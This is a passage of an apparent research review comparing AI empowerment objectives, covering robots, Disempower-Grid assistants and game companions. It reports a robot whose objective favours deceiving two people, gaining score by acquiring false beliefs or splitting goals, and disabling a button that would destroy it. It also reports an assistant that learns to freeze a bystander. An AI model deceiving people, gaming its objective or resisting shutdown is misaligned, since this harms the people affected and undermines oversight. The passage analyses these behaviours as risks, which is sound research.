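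Heitzig and Potham point out that the example gives the same result if the person averages over the robot's possible actions instead of assuming the worst one, because the buttons still look alike. But using the minimum has a more general advantage. If the robot rules out one of its actions, the minimum over the remaining ones can't be lower than before, whereas the average can fall if the action was helpful. So when the minimum is used, a robot's promise not to do something can't make a person's prospects look worse to them. This holds whatever the person's goal is, so the robot doesn't have to guess it.

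The computed figure can be wrong about what a person can do now. Suppose Ann can light her lamp with a switch that works six times in ten, or ask a robot that intends to help but hasn't promised to. The model predicts that she will use the switch, so it puts her effective chance of light at 0.6. Anyone who had lived with the robot for a month would ask it instead, and would get light every time. The predicted chance rises to 1 only once the robot promises, which gives the robot a good incentive to promise but understates what Ann can already do.

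### A given model of human behaviour

In 2026 Heitzig and Potham removed the minimum from the main formulas. The robot now receives a complete model of human behaviour from elsewhere, a policy π(s, g) that gives everyone's actions for every state and every combination of goals. The chance of reaching a goal becomes

C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s, and otherwise γ E[C(s′, g)]

or 0 if the interaction ends without the goal coming about. Individual power is I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ, as before. The earlier account of beliefs and habits survives in an appendix as one example of such a model.

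Heitzig and Potham prove that if a single, fully rational person gives some probability to every action the robot hasn't ruled out, the robot can't do better than to commit at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway, and it usually gains by doing so. This condition is much weaker than requiring the person to expect the worst. But the proof relies on there being only one person, because it assumes that better information about the robot never leaves that person worse off. With two people, better information can leave them jointly worse off.

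When the robot computes Ann's chances, it first averages Ben's behaviour over all the goals he might have. As with empowerment in bits, this order affects the result. On evenings when Ben wants dark, Ann always gets what she wants, and on evenings when he wants light, she always gets the opposite. Computed separately for each of his goals, her power would be 1 bit when he wants dark and minus infinity when he wants light. Averaging first gives −1 bit, which is finite but no different from what she would have if the lamp went on and off by itself.

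The average also leaves out any connection between people's goals. In the 2025 version, every goal is equally likely and each person's goal is drawn independently, partly because Heitzig and Potham want the robot to allow for people changing their minds at any time. If Ann and Ben both want light whenever they have guests, the calculation doesn't take that into account.

People don't choose best responses to the robot's policy in either version. Heitzig and Potham's reason is that people can't observe a policy. They can observe the robot's past actions, which are part of the state of the world, so the model can include how people adapt to them. An announcement counts as one of these actions, so people can respond to a plan only if the robot has announced it. Hammond and colleagues' job-market example similarly suggests holding people's policies fixed for changes they haven't heard about.

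The model of human behaviour then has to be right about situations that nobody has been in. Data on how people treat today's machines may be of little use for predicting how they would treat a robot that is trying to empower them. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that a prediction used for making decisions can change the behaviour it was meant to predict. They do not study how much one person can affect another's power, and suggest that studying it will take both game theory and observation of real people.

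### Why the robot does not add people's power

Both versions use a single set of predicted policies for everybody's figure, so they avoid the double counting that occurs when each person's figure assumes that the others are idle. Even so, the robot doesn't add the figures up. The 2026 version combines them as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ is a positive number that sets the aversion to inequality. Heitzig and Potham derive this from axioms, of which these do most of the work:

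- Individualism: P depends only on people's individual figures.
- Disempowerment Focus: adding a person whose power is unlimited leaves P unchanged.
- Delay Invariance: if every chance of success shrinks by the same factor, states keep their ranking.
- Inequality Aversion: moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, raises P.
- Limited Trade-Off: one person can suffer a loss so large that no gain by an equally powerful person makes up for it.
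- Single-Human Composition Additivity: if one person plays two unconnected games at once, the values of P add.

The last axiom covers only one person, and Heitzig and Potham note that they can't require the same for several people. With ξ = 1, if Ann and Ben have one lamp each, they have 1 bit each and P = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If each gets a second lamp, they have 2 bits each and P = −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1. So two unconnected pairs of lamps that each give P = 0 on their own give P = 1 together. In general, N people with I bits each have P = ξI − log₂ N, and doubling everyone's bits doubles only the first term.

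Heitzig and Potham trace the problem to Delay Invariance, but a plain sum of bits would also satisfy that axiom, because shrinking every chance by the same factor takes the same number of bits from everyone and leaves the ranking by total power unchanged. Concern for people with little power rules out a plain sum. Transferring power from someone with more to someone with less doesn't change the sum, a large enough gain by one person can outweigh any loss by another, and adding somebody with unlimited power makes the sum infinite. They therefore give up addition for fairness, not because of double counting.

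The protection for people with little power can be strong. With ξ = 1, no gain by one other person who has 1 bit can compensate for taking someone's only bit, but two such people can outweigh the loss if each ends up with more than 2 bits. In general, the last bit is safe from gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each, so protecting it against everyone else on Earth would take a ξ of about 33. The protection is much weaker for people with many options. The 2025 version combines people in the same way with ξ = 1. If Ann has k options and k is large, the robot would take one of them to give Ben two more when he also has k, or five more when he has 2k.

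Unless a person's power is infinite, counting them adds a positive term to the sum inside the logarithm and so lowers P. Leaving them out therefore raises P, even if they have a lot of power. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over population ethics and over who counts as human, similar to those that theories of welfare face.

### A dead bulb scores higher than a shared lamp

Applied to the lamps, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the formula gives some unwelcome results:

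| Arrangement | Ann's power (bits) | Ben's power (bits) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lamps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One lamp with the bulb removed | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| One lamp that only Ann's switch controls | 1 | −1 | −1.32 |
| The two-switch lamp | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| One lamp that goes on and off at random | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The robot would do best to give each person a lamp. If it has only one lamp, it would rather remove the bulb than leave both switches connected. A person who is certain of darkness can reliably reach one goal out of two, and the preference for reliability ranks that above an even chance of each for every ζ above 1. Removing the bulb also beats letting Ann and Ben take turns, because each evening would then have the value in the third row, but this lead depends on the exact numbers. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state, including the starting one, to fulfil some goal.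 That would raise all the individual figures above zero, but removing the bulb would still beat sharing the lamp.

The last two rows differ in a way that P doesn't measure. Ann and Ben could have light or dark whenever they liked by coordinating their switches, but they couldn't affect the random lamp. The axiom of Individualism removes this difference because the individual figures are the same in both cases. It therefore leaves out every power that people have only together, such as the power to vote out a government or hold a strike.

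Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that the robot could instead compute a figure for every group, from the group's chances of reaching collective goals, and base P on all of these. If Ann and Ben coordinate perfectly, as a pair they have 1 bit over the shared lamp, −1 bit over the random one and 0 bits over the dead one. Adding the pair to the formula as a third person gives −2.17 for the shared lamp and −2.58 for the random lamp, so the robot would no longer be indifferent between them. It would still prefer the dead lamp, at −1.58.

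Scoring groups again requires an assumption about what people expect of one another. If Ann and Ben both want light and each thinks the other's switch will stay down, they fail every time. As a pair, they have 0 bits of empowerment over the shared lamp, the same as if it had no bulb. Somebody has to decide how well each group would coordinate, and even ten people form 1,023 groups.

### What the robot would do to people's beliefs

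Heitzig and Potham expect a robot with this objective to behave well in many ways. It would avoid offering people more options than they can handle, ask for confirmation when a command might be a mistake, and divide resources equally unless concentrating them brings much greater benefits. Several of their other predictions depend directly on what people expect of one another.

Social norms are the most encouraging case. On a busy road where everyone expects everyone else to keep right, the robot predicts that people will do so and keeps right itself to avoid collisions. On an empty road with a single oncoming driver, a norm among humans doesn't reassure the driver, who in the 2025 model expects the worst of the robot. The robot then has reason to commit itself to one side, and it will choose the right if the driver usually keeps right.

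In other situations false expectations work better than true ones. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which two people each have a single goal and choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability ¾. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the other with probability ⅓. If both defect, each succeeds with probability ⅙. Each person therefore does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. The robot can choose only what to make each person believe about the other.

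| Beliefs | What they do | Chances of success | P (ζ = 2, ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One defects, one cooperates | 1 and ⅓ | −3.32 |
| Each wrongly expects the other to defect | Both cooperate | ¾ and ¾ | −1.83 |

In another equilibrium, each person defects 60% of the time and succeeds half the time, with P = −3. The robot does better by deceiving both people than it could at any equilibrium. Both believe their chance of success is ⅓ while their effective chance is ¾, and only the effective chance enters the objective.

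Heitzig and Potham suggest that the higher total might justify the deception. The deception is less attractive if the two meet again. Having seen each other cooperate, both may expect cooperation next time and defect, which would lower P to −6.17. To prevent this, the robot would have to keep deceiving them, and each round would give them more evidence against what it told them.

As a remedy, both papers propose reducing the robot's reward in proportion to the distance between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts, which would give it a reason to share its predictions. This penalty has to outweigh the robot's gain from deceiving people, and that gain varies between situations. The robot could also reduce the penalty without telling anyone anything, by getting people to behave as others already expect. As described, the penalty covers only beliefs about other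 people, not beliefs about the robot.

A robot's predictions about people's behaviour also determine which options it gives them. Suppose Ann can reach 100 goals, but a pill would put her into a permanent coma. Having the pill would increase her power by giving her one more option, but a far-sighted robot (γ = 0.99) would hand it over only if it thought the chance of her taking it was less than about one in a million per step. By similar reasoning, the robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, unless it thought they were very unlikely to press that button.

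Sometimes the calculation includes other people only as instruments. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models of money, agents each control one feature of the world and set it by tossing a coin, unless someone pays them for a particular setting. A person's power grows with the number of agents they can hire. If those agents are people, the model treats them as having no purposes of their own, and P does not count what they could do with the features they control.

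### If the model of other people is wrong

Suppose the robot wrongly believes that Ben never touches his switch. Ann's figure is then 1 bit instead of −1, and P rises from −2 to −1.32, although nothing in the room has changed. A robot that had any influence over the training of its own model could raise its score by acquiring false beliefs like this one. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and say the model of human behaviour is especially vulnerable to it. They want independent researchers to try to break the whole approach, including the training of the world model and the choice of possible goals.

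The list of goals can be manipulated in a similar way. Splitting "light" into a hundred slightly different kinds would add almost a hundred goals to Ann's list without giving her anything she cares about. A later paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, warns that a robot maximising this kind of power can exploit the way its goals were chosen. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the goals mechanically from the states of the world, so that nobody has to draw up a list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself, and their guarantees apply to real people only as far as the robot's model of them is accurate.

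A robot can also raise people's computed empowerment by changing the people. In the 2025 model, β may differ from state to state, and the robot has an incentive to bring about states where β is high. The formula gives the same credit for teaching Ann to think clearly as for making her single-minded about whatever goal she has, since both would raise β.

Heitzig and Potham propose a small amount of worst-case reasoning to guard against over-reliance on the robot. The robot would plan as if at every step it might break down, start acting at random, or turn into an agent that minimises people's power. Li and Dennis similarly protected teams of AI agents by assuming that an adversary sometimes takes over a teammate. Heitzig and Potham's proposal protects people if the robot fails, but it does not change the robot's assumptions about other people.

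It is hard to judge how much these problems matter in practice, because the only experiment in the two papers has a single human and so doesn't test how the robot would weigh one person's power against another's. In 2026 Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on testing the measures and estimating them in large worlds, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December of that year.

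## How does the assumption affect what an AI assistant learns to do?

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained AI assistants to help one simulated person, the user, while a second, the bystander, was in the same space. The experiments take place in Disempower-Grid, where the user and the bystander each walk towards a goal cell on a small grid. When someone reaches their goal, the goal usually moves to another open cell. Walls and boxes get in their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

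The main objective rewards the assistant for the user's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment isn't part of this reward, so any effect on it is a side effect. To measure the side effect, Yang and colleagues add up person i's empowerment over all the states in an episode, with a discount γ for delay:

J_i(π_A) = expected value of Σ_t γᵗ × (i's empowerment in state S_t)

The bystander's disempowerment is then

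D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A)

Here π_A is the trained assistant's policy, and π_ref is the policy of a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. If D_B is positive, the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the reference assistant. The two people follow the same policies in both terms, so the difference comes from the assistant.

Yang and colleagues prove that D_B is positive if the assistant chooses actions that hurt the bystander often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains from its other actions. This nearly restates the definition, so only the experiments can show how often it happens. In one layout from the first version of the paper, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box aside and leaves it where it traps the bystander in a hallway. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped out of the way.

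The main results come from 400 generated layouts on five-by-five grids. The generator starts the user in a spot that boxes can close off, puts boxes there, and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The results therefore apply to places where the user needs help and the bystander doesn't, and we can't use them to estimate how common disempowerment would be in ordinary rooms.

### Measuring influence with random walks

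The estimator looks three steps ahead. For each person, it works as follows:

1. Start from the current state and choose one of the person's possible actions.
2. Let the person take that action while the other person and the assistant act uniformly at random.
3. For the remaining two steps, let everyone act at random, including the person being measured.
4. Record the cell where the person ends up.
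5. Repeat this many times for every action, to estimate how likely each final cell is after each first action.
6. Compute the mutual information between the first action and the final cell, treating all first actions as equally likely.

This differs from the paper's formal definition, which is the information that all three of the person's actions carry about the state at the end:

E_i(s) = I(A₀, A₁, A₂; S₃ | S₀ = s)

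| | Formal definition | Estimator | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person being measured | Follows their actual policy | Takes each first action equally often, then moves at random | Plans a path to their goal |
| Other person | Follows their actual policy | Moves at random | Plans a path to their goal |
| Assistant | Follows its actual policy | Acts at random | Follows the policy it is learning |
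| What counts as an outcome | The whole state | The measured person's final cell | – |

The differences can be large. Suppose someone in a long, empty corridor moves one cell left or right at each step. In three steps they can reach four different cells, so their empowerment in the usual sense, defined as a capacity, is 2 bits. If they choose every step by tossing a coin, the formal definition gives 1.81 bits. The estimator gives only 0.31 bits, because the two random steps after the first make its effect harder to detect. If they always walk right towards a known goal, as a path planner would, the formal definition gives 0 bits because their actions never vary.

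The formal definition therefore doesn't suit the simulated people in training, because it would often give them almost no empowerment however free they were to move. The estimator avoids this by testing actions that the person wouldn't normally take. But it also replaces the trained assistant with one that acts randomly, so an assistant that was ready to block the bystander's every move would lower the bystander's estimated empowerment only if it had already created a state from which random movement reaches fewer cells.

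### An assistant that can freeze the bystander

Some of the assistants in Disempower-Grid have a body and can move only the boxes next to them. Others have no body and can move any box on the grid. One of these can also freeze the bystander for four steps. Across all conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, and the assistant with the freeze action produced both extremes:

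| | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant tries to increase | The user's estimated empowerment | The user's chance of reaching their goal |
| What it knows about the user's goal | Nothing | The goal itself |
| Layouts where the bystander lost empowerment | 27% | 96% |

Although the second objective is called goal inference, the paper's appendix has the assistant observe the user's goal, so it has nothing to infer.

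Yang and colleagues suggest that the assumption about the bystander explains the gap. The estimator assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant that maximises the user's estimated empowerment may have no reason to freeze the bystander. An assistant whose objective is for the user to reach a goal has to deal with a bystander who is actually going somewhere and may get in the way.

The explanation is plausible, but random movement doesn't always remove the reason to freeze someone. Suppose the estimator looks only one step ahead, and the user can step left, stay put, or step right through a doorway. A bystander who moves at random is in the doorway half the time.

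| Bystander | User's estimated empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Frozen beside the doorway | 1.58 |
| Moving at random | 1.13 |
| Frozen in the doorway | 0.92 |

If the bystander is assumed to move randomly, freezing them beside the doorway raises the user's empowerment by 0.46 bits, because the user no longer has to guess whether the way is clear. The gain would be 0.67 bits if the bystander were assumed to be about to walk into the doorway, and zero if they were assumed to be walking away. Assuming random movement can therefore weaken, remove, or create the assistant's incentive to freeze someone. It may usually weaken the incentive, since a random walker seldom gets far in three steps, but that depends on the layout.

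In the first version of the paper, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander in one hand-designed layout, and did so more often as training went on. The simulated people in that version had learned their policies by trial and error instead of planning paths, and the estimator may have changed since. Still, training an assistant only to maximise the user's empowerment can evidently lead it to freeze someone.

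The assumption of random movement applies only to the scores. During training, the assistant meets a bystander who is walking to a goal, and it learns which actions lead to high scores later. If the bystander is about to enter the user's corridor, freezing them now may keep the corridor clear. The assistant can learn this even though the estimator never predicts where the bystander is going.

The 27% figure may also partly reflect the reference assistant, which acts at random and so sometimes freezes the bystander. If one action in ten is a freeze and each freeze lasts four steps, the bystander spends roughly 30% of the time unable to move. A trained assistant that rarely freezes the bystander could then leave them with more empowerment than the reference assistant does, even if it sometimes blocks their path with boxes.

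The two objectives would lead to different behaviour even if nobody else were present. In the one-person simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the same state scored highest on empowerment, goal-based power and a third measure only about half the time. In Disempower-Grid, the assistant that knows the user's goal can clear one path and ignore the rest of the grid, while the other assistant has to keep many cells within the user's reach. The gap between 27% and 96% could come from this difference, from what each assistant knows, or from the assumption about the bystander.

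An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the empowerment objective and changing only how the bystander moves inside the estimator. One assistant would learn from the present scores, in which the bystander moves at random. Three others would learn from scores in which the bystander stands still, walks to their goal, or makes whichever moves leave the user with the least empowerment. The layouts, the horizon, the assistant's observations and the bystander's real behaviour in training would stay the same. The experimenters would count how often each assistant froze the bystander, and measure the bystander's losses with the same estimator for every assistant so that the results could be compared.

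If Yang and colleagues are right, freezing should be much more common when the estimator assumes the bystander walks to a goal than when it assumes they move at random. If freezing stays rare, the gap must come mostly from the other differences between the objectives. Training one assistant on one layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so 400 layouts would take about 20 hours for each assumption.

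### Game characters that average over the player's moves

Game researchers had already seen a change of assumption alter a character's behaviour. In 2016 Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled companion for the player of a dungeon game. It chooses the action with the highest expected value of

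α_P E_P + α_C E_C + α_T E_T

E_P is the player's empowerment and E_C is the companion's own. E_T, called transfer empowerment, is how much the companion's actions can affect what the player senses. This last term keeps the companion close enough to help. The weights, chosen by experiment, are 0.5 for E_P, 0.2 for E_C and 0.3 for E_T.

The characters take turns, so the companion has to predict the player's next move to compute its own later empowerment. It assumes the player is equally likely to make any possible move, including shooting the companion, so it may avoid standing where the player could hit it.

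Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this by changing how the companion predicts the player's moves, while keeping its objective the same. The companion now ignores any move by the player that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero, which they call trust. Suppose the player has four possible moves when the companion stands nearby, and these would leave the companion with 3, 3, 3 and 0 bits. A spot out of range is worth 2.5 bits whatever the player does. If it considers only its own empowerment, the original companion values the nearby spot at 2.25 bits and moves away. With trust, it values the nearby spot at 3 bits and stays.

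In the test scene, the correction made the companion more likely to stay within the player's range. The evidence is a map of the companion's empowerment and a video, with no success rates. Still, it shows that changing only the prediction of another person's moves can determine whether a companion keeps its distance or stays close.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, reversed the sign of the player's term to create enemies. The default weights are 0.5 for the enemy's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer empowerment. In one scene, an enemy pushed the player into lava and blocked their way back. When it could also heal, it kept the player barely alive in the lava, with too little health to escape. This kept the player's empowerment low while preserving some of the enemy's own, since it could still affect the player.

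The enemy also treats the player's moves as equally likely. Minimax search, a classic method for playing games such as chess, instead assumes that the opponent will choose the reply worst for the searcher. In the example with four moves, minimax would value the nearby spot at 0 bits. If the spot out of range were worth only 2 bits, a character that averages over the player's moves would stay near the player, while one using minimax would still move away. Programs also usually use minimax to win or get a high score, whereas these characters compare how many distinguishable futures each action leaves open.

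Averaging can make an enemy underestimate the player's common sense. One flying enemy escaped from the player by crossing the lava, but its model assumed the player was no more likely to stay on safe ground than to follow it. Guckelsberger and colleagues propose modelling the player as someone who tries to increase their own empowerment. They advise against assuming that the player wants to reduce the enemy's empowerment, because many players would rather avoid enemies than fight them. Their proposal would replace a fixed random policy with something closer to a best response, without assuming the worst case.

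The helpers that Shah and colleagues simulate assume that everyone else, including the agent they are helping, takes zero action. They have no transfer term, so they aren't rewarded for being able to influence that agent.

### Adding the user's and the bystander's empowerment

Yang and colleagues also tried to protect the bystander by rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment:

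J_U(π_A) + J_B(π_A)

Yang and colleagues credit the idea to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues' *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), which used a group measure to help teams of AI agents coordinate. But that measure, joint empowerment, is the agents' joint capacity over the next state, not a sum of individual values. The 2020 paper also added it to a reward for completing the team's task, while Yang and colleagues train their assistant on the sum alone. The weighted sum in the 2016 game companion is a closer precedent.

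Joint empowerment did help the teams. In one task, three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding. With a standard training method, they succeeded in 80.5% of episodes and had a collision rate of 53.3%. Adding joint empowerment raised the success rate to 95.9% and lowered the collision rate to 13.3%. The improvement makes sense because agents about to collide have less room to manoeuvre, which lowers the group's capacity. But all the agents shared the same reward, so these experiments couldn't test what happens when helping one person harms another.

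Yang and colleagues tested the sum in 110 variations of one layout. The walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same, but the goal and the key that people had to collect before entering the goal both moved. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block the hallway with a box.

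When the assistant maximised the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 affected layouts and didn't change significantly in the other 48%. These two percentages may be swapped, because an appendix to the first version counts 51 layouts where it rose and 55 where it didn't. Compared with a random assistant, the bystander's empowerment was on average only 2.08% higher in the first group and 0.59% lower in the second.

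Across the 106 layouts, this protection meant that the user reached goals less often than with an assistant that served only the user, while the bystander reached them more often. In the original layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant. The first version of the paper treats the user's loss as a reason to doubt the objective, since the assistant's job is to help the user. The revision adds that such an assistant might be better aligned with the interests of society as a whole.

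The estimator has the user, the bystander and the assistant all move at random, whichever person's empowerment it is computing. Apart from sampling error, the sum of the two people's figures is therefore a lower bound on how much information their first moves together give about where both of them end up, so it can't count the same influence twice.

But the sum is computed for people who move at random beside an assistant that also moves at random. It doesn't measure the information that the two path planners convey on their way to their goals. It also isn't a lower bound on what they could convey beside the trained assistant, which might block them in ways that a random assistant wouldn't.

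An assistant that maximizes the sum can still reduce the bystander's empowerment. If the user's empowerment rises from 0.1 to 0.4 bits while the bystander's falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the sum rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The assistant protected the bystander in these layouts because it could help the user in ways that reduced the bystander's empowerment less, and other layouts may not allow that. Yang and colleagues also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what actions each of them could take. With ten bystanders and equal weights, the user would be only one of eleven people whose empowerment the assistant was trying to increase.
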